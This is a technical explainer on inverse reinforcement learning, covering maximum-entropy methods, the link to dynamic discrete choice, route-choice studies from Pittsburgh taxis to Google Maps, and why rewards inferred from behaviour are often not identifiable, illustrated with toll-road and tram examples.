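# What inverse reinforcement learning can infer about an agent's motives and about why its trajectories resemble each other

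## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goals of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, an observer has a record of what the agent did and looks for the reward function that would account for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it. Roboticists now use such methods to copy skilled pilots and drivers, and transport researchers use them to model how people choose their routes. Economists have a closely related tradition, dynamic discrete choice, which developed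 separately but arrived at much the same equations.

A fitted reward function sometimes describes what somebody wanted, but it can also look like such a description without being one. People can do the same thing for different reasons, or for a reason that has little to do with what they want, and the record of what they did may look the same in every case.

### A decision problem and its parts

Suppose ten drivers make a total of 100 trips from the same suburb to the same town centre. Route A takes 20 minutes and has a toll. Routes B and C are free but take 30 and 35 minutes. The drivers take A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times.

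Most researchers describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations the agent can be in (here, the junction the car has reached), and its *actions* are the choices open in each state (here, the turns). *Transitions* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got to the junction. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, perhaps minus one for every minute on the road and a further deduction at the toll gate. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. Discounting hardly matters on a half-hour drive, but it matters a great deal when someone is deciding whether to study for a degree.

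A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, so the drivers have left 100 trajectories. The value of a policy from a starting state is the discounted reward it brings on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy scores at least as high on this measure as any other policy. With minus one point per minute, minus five for the toll and no discounting, route A totals −25, B −30 and C −35, so the optimal driver takes A every time. If the toll penalty is more than ten points, the optimal driver takes B every time. Somebody drove C ten times, but no toll makes it the best road for someone who dislikes time on the road, because it is slower than B and costs the same.

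### The inverse problem

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or a set of its perfectly observed trajectories. In this classical version, the observer knows the states, actions and transitions of the Markov decision process, but not its reward function.

According to Arora and Doshi, Russell saw two advantages in inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. First, it could use behaviour to build a model of what drives a human or an animal, which is hard to specify by hand. Second, a reward function transfers better to new environments than a policy, which is a set of instructions for one environment. A small change in the environment can make the policy useless, but the reward function still applies and the agent can use it to plan again. Ng and Russell kept both ideas in *Algorithms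 for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they proposed using the method to find out what a natural system optimises and for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations.

Ng and Russell worked through three cases. In the first two, the observer knows the agent's entire policy, and the reward is either a table with an entry for each state or, when there are too many states to list, a weighted sum of measured features. In the third, more realistic case, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. All three cases have a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. In the extreme example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Their remedy was to prefer a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They rightly presented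 this as a heuristic for choosing one answer, since the agent's behaviour gives no particular reason to think its own reward has that property.

Ng and Russell also assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but the ten drivers violate that assumption if only minutes and tolls count. So the observer needs another rule connecting reward to behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes this rule, the "model of behavior", in the problem's definition, because the problem is not fully specified until a researcher picks one. The best-known choice is the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so better routes are more likely but worse ones still occur.

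That formula is consistent with more than one explanation of a driver's behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the economics and machine-learning traditions and finds the same choice probabilities in both. In the economists' account, each driver always does what is best for her, but her choices look random because she responds to things the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning account, randomness is part of the policy itself. Since the probabilities are the same in both accounts, the ten trips on route C could be lapses or choices made for good reasons that nobody recorded.

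### Predicting, reproducing and explaining

People use inverse reinforcement learning to predict what an agent will do next, to find a reward that reproduces its behaviour, or to find the motive that produced that behaviour. The literature often conflates these aims. A motive is what the agent is trying to bring about, as distinct from its beliefs, its constraints and its way of planning.

An observer can predict an agent's choices without inferring a reward. After counting the 100 trips, the observer can predict that the next will use route A with probability 0.6, which is a good forecast if nothing changes. The equivalent in machine learning is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to recorded choices. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model routes and daily schedules, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) consider behaviour cloning appropriate while conditions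 stay close to those in the data, but warn that it does not recover a reward.

Reproducing behaviour through a reward is more ambitious, and it can succeed without recovering the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Arora and Doshi describe a project that learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. For an engineer who wants the helicopter to fly well, the 24 weights don't need to match anything in the pilot's mind.

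For other purposes, researchers want the weights themselves. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian version of the method in 2007, distinguished apprenticeship from cases such as preference elicitation, where the goal is to know the reward. These two goals need different tests. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one measure for the distance between the expert's trajectories and the imitator's, and another for the error in the reward's parameters. Researchers can use the second measure only if they know the true reward. They know it in a simulation where they wrote the reward themselves, but with real drivers they have only the trips.

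In the toll example, scores can reproduce drivers' choices without explaining them. Suppose each route's score is the natural logarithm of its share of trips: −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. Under the exponential rule, these scores reproduce the 60%, 30% and 10% shares exactly. Rawat and Rust warn about this construction because it fits any observed behaviour perfectly. The scores don't depend on travel time or the toll, so the forecast would still be 60%, 30% and 10% if the council abolished the toll.

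A second reward function scores the routes by minutes and toll. The drivers took B three times as often as C, for a saving of five minutes. At that rate, a saving of ten minutes should make A nine times as popular as B. A is only twice as popular, so the toll must be cancelling about seven minutes of its advantage. This reward function also reproduces the 100 trips exactly. Without the toll, it predicts a ratio of 27 to 3 to 1, or about 87 trips on A, 10 on B and 3 on C, which differs from the first reward function's prediction by 27 trips.

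Economists care about preferences because they want to make forecasts of this kind. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data hold little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under rates that Danes had never faced. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. These results depend on the estimated preferences being the real ones, or at least close enough to predict what people would do under the new taxes.

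*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) claims that recovering the costs behind observed routes lets an analyst study why people choose them. That holds if people chose the routes because of those costs. The minutes-and-toll reward gives the toll a weight of seven minutes, which could reflect thrift or something else that keeps people away from toll gates.

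### Why two trips might look the same

Tran and colleagues make a similar point about a commuter who bypasses a tolled road. The detour could reflect sensitivity to price, a deadline at a child's school, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion caused by other travellers. They note that a sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the detour whichever of the six explains it. Similarly, several different arrangements would produce the ten drivers' 100 trips, but their trips would differ once the council abolished the toll.

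The drivers may share a motive. Everyone wants to arrive quickly without spending much, everyone strikes roughly the same balance, and the spread across three roads is noise. Then the forecast of 87 trips on A is reasonable. (Ten cars will not clog a road. With a whole city switching, A would no longer take 20 minutes, and the forecast would need a model of traffic as well.)

The drivers may instead have different motives for taking the same road. Suppose people in a hurry make some of the 60 trips on A, and a driver who pays the toll because it keeps the road quiet makes the others. On B, 20 trips avoid the toll and 10 pass a nursery. Without the toll, the 20 trips that avoided it move to A and the nursery trips stay on B, while the driver who likes quiet may well leave A. Route A could end up with about 80 trips, close to the forecast for a single shared motive, and you couldn't tell from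 the total that one driver had moved from A to B.

Another possibility is that the drivers share a false belief. Suppose the drivers who made the 40 trips off A want the same things as the others but think the toll is three times its real price. They would switch to A if they heard that the toll had been abolished, but they would also switch if a sign showed the correct price while the toll remained. Abolishing the toll without their knowledge would not make any of them switch. If they instead believe wrongly that A is always jammed, they may stay on B and C even when they know the toll is gone.

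When the toll is abolished, constraints can produce the largest jump in trips on route A or none. If the 40 trips belong to drivers who lack the electronic tag that the toll gates require, A could go from 60 trips to 100, even though those drivers never minded paying the toll. If they drive vans too tall for a bridge on A, the figure stays at 60. A constraint can also keep people on the toll road. For example, a parent with 25 minutes to reach the school gate takes A at almost any price. Tran and colleagues object to writing prohibitions into the reward as very strong dislikes, because a finite penalty leaves the impossible action available. The model would still predict an occasional trip on A by a van too tall for the bridge.

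If drivers choose routes by habit, their choices should change very little, at least at first. Drivers who settled on a route years ago and never reconsidered will produce 60, 30 and 10 again the morning after abolition, and perhaps for months, until roadworks force them to reconsider. Habit is also hard to fit into the formal set-up. Tran and colleagues point out that habitual plans can violate the Markov assumption, since what the driver does at a junction depends on more than the junction. The modeller has to include the relevant memory in the state.

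Finally, all ten drivers may obey one navigation app, which spreads them across the three roads. Their trips then resemble each other because of the app, and the 100 trajectories are evidence about its routing formula. The only thing they show about the drivers is that they obey the app. If the formula counts tolls, every driver it reroutes will switch as soon as the map data update; otherwise, nobody will switch.

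This last case is realistic. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust interpret the trips as revealing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Tran and colleagues caution that a platform selected the routes in the Barnes study, so the routes may not reveal the population's preferences. This caution may not matter much for recommending routes, but it seems right if the aim is to learn what the travellers wanted.

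The same table of 100 trips therefore supports forecasts for route A ranging from 60 to 100. Researchers seldom get to see which forecast is correct. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) includes a similar test, in which several models predict how drivers would reroute after a road closed. No data from such a closure existed, so the new model's predictions were judged by intuition, and they looked as expected. Tran and colleagues find little evidence across the field on how people respond to actual interventions. Even abolishing the toll would settle only part of the question, because a count that stayed at 60 on A could be explained by habit, tall vans, drivers who had not heard the news, or an app with no toll in its formula.

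## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning works

The forecast of 87 trips on route A used an exponential rule that turns scores for minutes and tolls into shares of trips. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derived that rule from a principle for choosing among probability distributions when more than one fits the data.

### From feature counts to the exponential rule

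The method starts from feature counts, which are the totals over a trajectory of each measured property that the reward depends on. For the ten drivers, these properties are travel time, in units of ten minutes, and the number of toll gates. Route A has feature counts f = (2, 1), route B has (3, 0) and route C has (3.5, 0). The average over the 100 trips is (2.45, 0.6). The reward of a trajectory τ is θ·f(τ), the sum of its feature counts weighted by θ, which holds one weight per feature.

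The fitted model has to reproduce those averages. If the drivers' true reward is a weighted sum of these two features, any behaviour with the same averages earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for apprenticeship learning depends on this fact. But many distributions can share an average. If we ignore the toll and require only an average of 24.5 minutes, the actual split of 60% of trips on A, 30% on B and 10% on C achieves it, but so does 55% on A and 45% on B, or 70% on A and 30% on C.

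Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, following a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0.61 for the 70–30 split, 0.69 for the 55–45 split and 0.90 for the actual one. The highest value consistent with an average of 24.5 minutes is 0.91, at roughly 62% on A, 23% on B and 14% on C. The idea is that any less even distribution would favour some route without justification from the averages. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a justification from game theory. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss.

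The exponential comes out of the calculus. Write f̃ for the observed averages. To maximise entropy while matching f̃ and keeping the probabilities summing to one, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each condition:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0, and therefore

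$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$$

Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7.

This derivation does not assume that the drivers want anything. The weights θ are multipliers that make the model match the data, and the interpretation of θ·f as a reward comes afterwards. Gleave and Toyer call that interpretation "somewhat" justified because the equations for computing the model closely resemble the standard equations for planning with a reward.

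### Fitting the weights

The multipliers still need values. Maximising entropy under these constraints turns out to be the same problem as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that makes the recorded trips as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood per trip is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta} = \tilde f - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, f(\tau)$$

or observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects. When actions have certain outcomes, the likelihood has no false peaks, so an algorithm can follow the gradient uphill until the two sets of counts agree.

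With both weights at zero, the three routes are equally likely, and an average trip in the model takes 2.83 units of time and passes 0.33 toll gates. The drivers' actual trips took less time and passed more toll gates, so the first step makes the weight on time negative and the weight on tolls positive, which would mean that the drivers liked paying tolls. As the time weight falls, the model gives route A too much probability, and this pushes the toll weight back below zero. The weights converge to −2.20 for time and −1.50 for the toll.

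| Route | Time (tens of minutes) | Toll gates | θ·f | exp(θ·f) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | −5.90 | 0.00274 | 60% |
| B | 3.0 | 0 | −6.59 | 0.00137 | 30% |
| C | 3.5 | 0 | −7.69 | 0.00046 | 10% |

The table uses the weights before rounding, −2.197 and −1.504. The three exponentials sum to Z = 0.00457, and dividing each by Z gives exactly 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The toll counts as much as 1.504/2.197 = 0.68 units of time, or 6.8 minutes.

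The exact fit is not evidence for the model. The average toll alone fixes A's share at 60%, and the average time then fixes the split between B and C, so the entropy principle has no effect on the shares. With three routes and two features, the model would have fitted any other shares just as exactly, provided every route had some trips. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the method gives a unique reward and so resolves the ambiguity of the inverse problem. The reward is unique only among weighted sums of the features the researcher chose, and only if those features aren't redundant. Other rewards outside that set produce the same behaviour, including those that differ by potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged.

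### Computing the model on a road network

A real network has far too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues use two passes of dynamic programming, a technique that solves a long problem by solving it once for each state.

The backward pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1, and works towards the origin:

$$Z(s) = \sum_{a} e^{\theta\cdot f(s,a)}\, Z(s'), \qquad P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(s,a)}\, Z(s')}{Z(s)}$$

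Here s′ is the junction that turn a leads to, and Z(s) is the total weight of all paths from s to the destination. Suppose B and C follow the same free road as far as a fork. At the first junction, the turn towards A leads to a weight of 0.00274, and the turn onto the free road leads to 0.00137 + 0.00046 = 0.00183, so 60% of drivers turn towards A. At the fork, B's weight is three times C's, so three quarters of the remaining 40% of drivers take B. That is 30% of all drivers, the same answer as before, calculated without listing complete routes.

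The forward pass places one driver at the origin and uses these turn probabilities to spread the driver's probability along the network, which gives the expected number of visits to each road segment. Multiplying these visits by each segment's features gives the expected feature counts, which the algorithm uses to compute the gradient. It then adjusts θ and runs both passes again.

Loops can make the sum over paths grow without limit, because a driver may in principle circle the block any number of times and every extra lap adds another path. If the reward for driving is negative enough, additional laps soon contribute almost nothing, but the sum can still diverge when the reward is close to zero. Google's researchers ran into this problem on real road networks, where training became unstable as rewards approached zero.

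The likelihood version of the method also allows rewards that aren't weighted sums of features. Gleave and Toyer point out that a neural network can replace θ·f as the reward and be trained with the same kind of gradient. The entropy argument doesn't apply in that case, but they say the method still seems to work well in practice.

### When actions have uncertain results

So far, each turn has led to one known place. Now suppose a driver can choose between a road that always takes 20 minutes and a ferry road that takes 10 minutes if the ferry is in and 60 if it isn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the driver can't know beforehand which will happen. The ferry road takes 35 minutes on average, so a driver who dislikes time on the road should usually avoid it.

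Ziebart and colleagues handled such cases with an approximation that multiplies each path's exponential by the probability of its chance events. With the fitted time weight and no toll, the sure road gets a weight of 0.0123. Catching the ferry gets half of 0.111, or 0.056, and missing it gets almost zero. The model therefore gives an 82% probability to trips that catch the ferry. No driver could catch it that often, since the ferry is in only half the time. Gleave and Toyer trace the error to how the formula treats luck. In effect, an agent can choose a good outcome and take a penalty the size of the logarithm of its probability, so the model makes gambles seem more attractive than they are.

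Snoswell and colleagues later derived this formula properly. They showed that, among the distributions that match the feature counts, it describes the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) from the environment's own dynamics. They also found that the published algorithm computed only approximate gradients when transitions were random, which the original researchers confirmed, and that an exact algorithm recovered rewards better. Even with the new derivation, the formula still treats drivers as if they could control the ferry.

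The usual remedy is *causal entropy*, which Ziebart and two of his co-authors from the 2008 paper introduced in 2010. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from chance events in the world. Causal entropy counts only the first:

$$H = E_{\pi}\Big[-\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Maximising it while matching feature counts leads to the soft Bellman equations:

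$$Q(s,a) = \theta\cdot f(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning algorithms, V(s) is the largest of the Q values. Here V(s) is a "soft" maximum, which is always somewhat higher than the largest Q value, so even a near-duplicate of an existing road adds value to a junction. Q now averages over chance events before the exponential. The ferry road has a Q value of −7.69 and the sure road −4.39, so about one driver in 28 takes the ferry road. Without chance events, V is the logarithm of Z, and the two versions of the method coincide.

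### Two readings of the randomness

In the economists' account, the drivers' choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything behind them. John Rust's model of 1987 represents the unseen part as a private amount ε that each driver adds to the score of every option before taking the best one. Rawat and Rust set out the assumptions under which this matches the machine-learning model. The private amounts must add to the reward, arrive fresh and independently for each option and each decision, and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel or type-1 extreme-value distribution. Under those conditions, the probability that an option comes out best is

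$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

where σ sets the size of the private amounts. The expected value of the best option is σ log Σ exp(Q/σ), so with σ = 1 the soft Bellman equations return unchanged. Tran and colleagues add a third member to the family, the recursive logit model of transport research, which builds up a route choice from successive choices of road segment.

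In the toll example, the private amounts have a standard deviation equivalent to about 5.8 minutes of driving. Under the Gumbel curve, the private amount for a chosen option averages −σ log P, where σ is the curve's scale and P is the probability of choosing that option. Drivers who took A therefore had unseen reasons for it worth about 2.3 minutes on average, and drivers who took C had unseen reasons worth about 10.5 minutes. So in the economists' reading, the ten trips on C, the slowest road, had the strongest hidden reasons behind them.

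In the machine-learning reading, the agent maximises its reward plus σ times the entropy of its policy, as if it valued randomising for its own sake. This reading does not require the agent to have hidden reasons. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their decision rules, but there are more plausible versions. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy term as a way to model random mistakes. Rawat and Rust cite work by Matejka and McKay that derives the same probabilities by assuming that it takes effort to find out which option is best, although only for a single decision.

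The choice of reading matters when someone uses the model to judge what is good for the drivers. Suppose the council closes route C, and its ten trips move to A and B in the existing proportion of two to one. If the drivers had good hidden reasons for choosing C, the closure leaves drivers worse off by an average of about half a minute per trip. If they chose C by mistake, the closure leaves them better off by about 0.7 minutes per trip, counting the toll as 6.8 minutes. Both calculations use the same data, fitted weights and predicted traffic.

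Both readings also leave out a driver who passes the same nursery every morning. Her reason stays the same from trip to trip, but the standard model draws new private amounts each time.

### From 25 taxi drivers to Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles, and they split them into about 13,000 trips. The road network had over 300,000 states. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the model to a fifth of the remainder and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Twenty-two features described each route by its road types, speeds, lane counts and turns.

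Given the origin and destination of each test trip, the model predicted the most likely route. On average, that route shared 78.8% of the distance with the one the taxi driver took, and in 53.0% of trips the overlap was at least 90%. (Rawat and Rust report the 78.8% as the share of paths predicted correctly, which overstates the result.) Simply predicting the fastest route gave 72.4% and 43.1%, so most of the accuracy was available without the learned weights, which added six to ten percentage points. The best rival method, which assumes that drivers choose each turn according to the best route that follows it, gave 77.7% and 50.8%. The researchers believed this was the largest inverse reinforcement learning problem attempted as of 2008.

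The weights are less clear as evidence of the drivers' motives. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but of the model's features, only road speed measured any of these directly. A penalty on hard left turns could reflect the wait for a gap in traffic or the fear of being hit. The model also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which makes it less likely to predict routes made of many short segments. The size of this penalty depends on how the map divides roads into segments, although drivers may well dislike junctions too. The model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so the study could not have shown that two of them took the same road for different reasons.

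Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the approach to a worldwide road network of 200 million states. The study used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from people using the app's navigation. Training the final model took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over a large cluster.

The gains of 16 to 24% in route quality are relative, and a route counts as correct only if it matches the driver's route exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% over a baseline that used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. That is a gain of about seven percentage points, or 15.9% of the baseline. The 24.1% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested only in nine metropolitan areas. Seven points is a large improvement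 for a service used on this scale, though about half of the routes still differ somewhere from the driver's.

The source of the improvement affects what the learned reward can show about drivers' motives. In the nine test areas, the same baseline matched 42.7% of car trips, and a reward with weights on ordinary road features matched 45.5%. Giving every road segment its own adjustable number, which accounts for nearly all of the 360 million parameters, raised that to 49.3%, and a neural network added one more point. About half of the gain therefore came from the numbers for individual segments, which can reflect a pleasant view, a badly timed traffic light or an error in the map. Barnes and colleagues found such an error in Nottingham, where the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model assigned the gated segment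 a large positive reward. This improved the recommended routes, but it didn't mean that drivers wanted to reach the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will inadvertently learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

They also trained a separate reward for each region and found that accuracy dropped when they applied one region's reward to another. They take this as evidence of local preferences, but differences in road quality, traffic law or map-making would also produce the drop.

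Their comparison of planning models is even less informative about how drivers think. The maximum-entropy model spreads probability over all routes to the destination. Their own method does this for a set number of steps, ten in the best version, and assumes the single best route after that. With the richest reward, it matched 50.3% of car trips exactly in the nine areas, against 50.1% for the maximum-entropy model and 49.9% for a model that randomises only over the next turn. It also trained 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may compare all the routes nearby and approximate the rest. That is plausible, but their method's lead over the maximum-entropy model is under a quarter of a percentage point, and they judged significance at a threshold of 0.122 instead of the customary 0.05.

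## What behaviour reveals about a single reward function

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from a case without the difficulties met so far, in which one agent pursues one reward, the maximum-entropy model describes her exactly, and an observer can watch her for as long as they like. If the agent can get from any state to any other, she will eventually try every action in every state many times, so the observer can work out her policy and the transition probabilities by counting. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of this kind would determine it, and even in this case the reward usually isn't identifiable.

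### All the rewards that fit one policy

Ng and Russell's zero reward makes every policy optimal, but ruling it out doesn't help much to identify the agent's reward function. If the agent always takes the best action, her behaviour is also optimal under a reward function that gives one point for whatever she does in each state and nothing for anything else.

The maximum-entropy model excludes the zero reward in most cases. Under this model, an agent whose reward is constant spreads her choices evenly (at least when every state offers the same number of actions), so a constant reward can't explain someone who picks one option four times out of five. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking that no reward can ever be recovered. They are right that it is a poor example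 for this model, but a less obvious ambiguity remains.

It follows from the soft Bellman equations. In the fitted model, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, E[V(s')]$$

The observer knows π, γ and the transitions, but not V, the value of being in each state. Behaviour doesn't supply it either, because any function ν of the state can take its place:

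$$r_{\nu}(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, E[\nu(s')]$$

To check this, suppose ν is the value function for this reward. Then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s). Summing exp Q(s,a) over actions gives exp ν(s), because the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of that sum is ν(s), as the equations require. The equations have only one solution, so ν is the value function and π is the policy. Cao and colleagues prove that every ν gives exactly one reward that fits, and that no other rewards fit. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n numbers in the reward remain free, one for each state.

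Any two rewards in this set differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] for some function Φ. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. It adds Φ for the agent's current state and subtracts γΦ for the state she moves to. When she arrives, Φ for the new state is added, which after discounting cancels the subtraction. Over a whole trajectory only the Φ of the starting state is left, which she can't change. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states that potential shaping never changes the policy and that two rewards that produce the same policy always differ by potential shaping. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a version for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

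### A courier with three possible motives

A courier takes one tram an hour. From either of two stops, the red tram takes her to the town centre and the blue tram takes her to the suburb. Wherever she is, she takes the red tram 80% of the time. Her discount factor is 0.9. Here are three of the infinitely many rewards that produce exactly this behaviour:

| Stop and tram | ν = 0 at both stops | ν = 1.54 in the centre, 0 in the suburb | ν = 0 in the centre, 2 in the suburb |
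|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, red | −0.22 | −1.61 | 1.78 |
| Suburb, blue | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.41 |
| Centre, red | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Centre, blue | −1.61 | −0.07 | −3.41 |

The middle column describes a courier who likes the centre. She gets 1.54 more points for each hour she starts there, and she doesn't care which tram she rides. The last column describes a courier who likes the suburb, which is worth two points more to her than the centre. But riding the blue tram is worth 3.19 points less to her than riding the red one, so she seldom takes the blue tram. The two couriers have opposite preferences about where to be, but we couldn't tell them apart from their rides, however many we recorded.

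In the first column, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. Both stops have a value of zero, so the courier prefers neither. The reward records only that she takes the red tram 80% of the time. The log-share scores for the toll routes were a reward of the same kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that fitting a reward of this form is equivalent to behaviour cloning, so calling the result a reward adds no information to a table of her choices.

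While the trams run as usual, it doesn't matter which of the three rewards the observer picks. They come apart when something changes. Suppose the operator swaps the two routes, so that red now goes to the suburb and blue to the centre, and the courier knows it. The table gives the predicted share of red rides after the swap and in two other situations:

| Reward | Trams as usual | Routes swapped | Discount factor of 0.5 | Last ride before she quits |
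|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the policy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Likes the centre | 80% | 20% | 68% | 50% |
| Likes the suburb, dislikes blue | 80% | 99% | 90% | 96% |

Under the first reward, all states have the same value, so no change to the transitions, such as where a tram goes, can alter the prediction. That would be correct for a courier who boards the red tram out of habit. But the reward wrongly predicts that a courier who wants to reach the centre will keep riding to the suburb four times out of five.

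The swap exposes differences that potential shaping was supposed to make harmless. In the form that Ng, Harada and Russell studied, the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it still cancels when the routes change. A table with one entry for each stop and tram stays fixed when the routes change. In the last column, the blue tram's score still includes the penalty for arriving in the suburb after the tram starts going to the centre.

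### Using changes to narrow the set

An observer who saw the courier's rides before and after the swap could reject at least two of the three rewards. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take two policies that come from the same reward but under different discount factors or different transitions. If the two environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both policies, apart from an added constant. "Enough" has an exact meaning. A change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in one environment must not also count as potential shaping in the other, unless it only adds a constant. Written out, the condition is that

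$$w(s) - \gamma E[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \tilde E[\tilde w(s')] \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only if w or w̃ is constant, where the tildes mark the second environment. For the courier, either the swapped routes or the second discount factor would do. Two policies supply four numbers, and her reward has only three to determine once the constant is set aside, so one number is left over as a check. If no reward fits both policies, one of the assumptions is wrong.

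In practice the change has to be large. Suppose the operator sends one red tram in ten back to the suburb because of breakdowns, instead of swapping the routes. The condition still holds, but a courier who likes the centre now takes red 78% of the time, while the logarithm of her old policy predicts 80%. The observer would need about 1,200 rides to reduce the standard error to half of that gap. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of linear algebra. The recovered reward is stable only if the system of equations is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policy don't cause large errors in the reward.

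The theorem also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, which limits its use for explaining why people behave alike. An observer who wants to know whether two couriers ride the red tram for the same reason can't start by assuming that they do. The observer could watch one courier before and after the swap, but would have to trust that the new timetable didn't change what she wants. The observer would also need to know her discount factor, and that she plans the way the model assumes.

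Deadlines help for a similar reason. Nothing follows the courier's last ride, so her choice depends only on how much she likes each of the two trams at that stop. A courier who only likes being in the centre has already had her reward for being there, so she is indifferent between the trams. On the ride before, her choice also depends on which stop she would rather be at next. If the reward doesn't change from one ride to the next, observing these two rides many times from the same starting stop is enough to determine the whole reward up to a constant.

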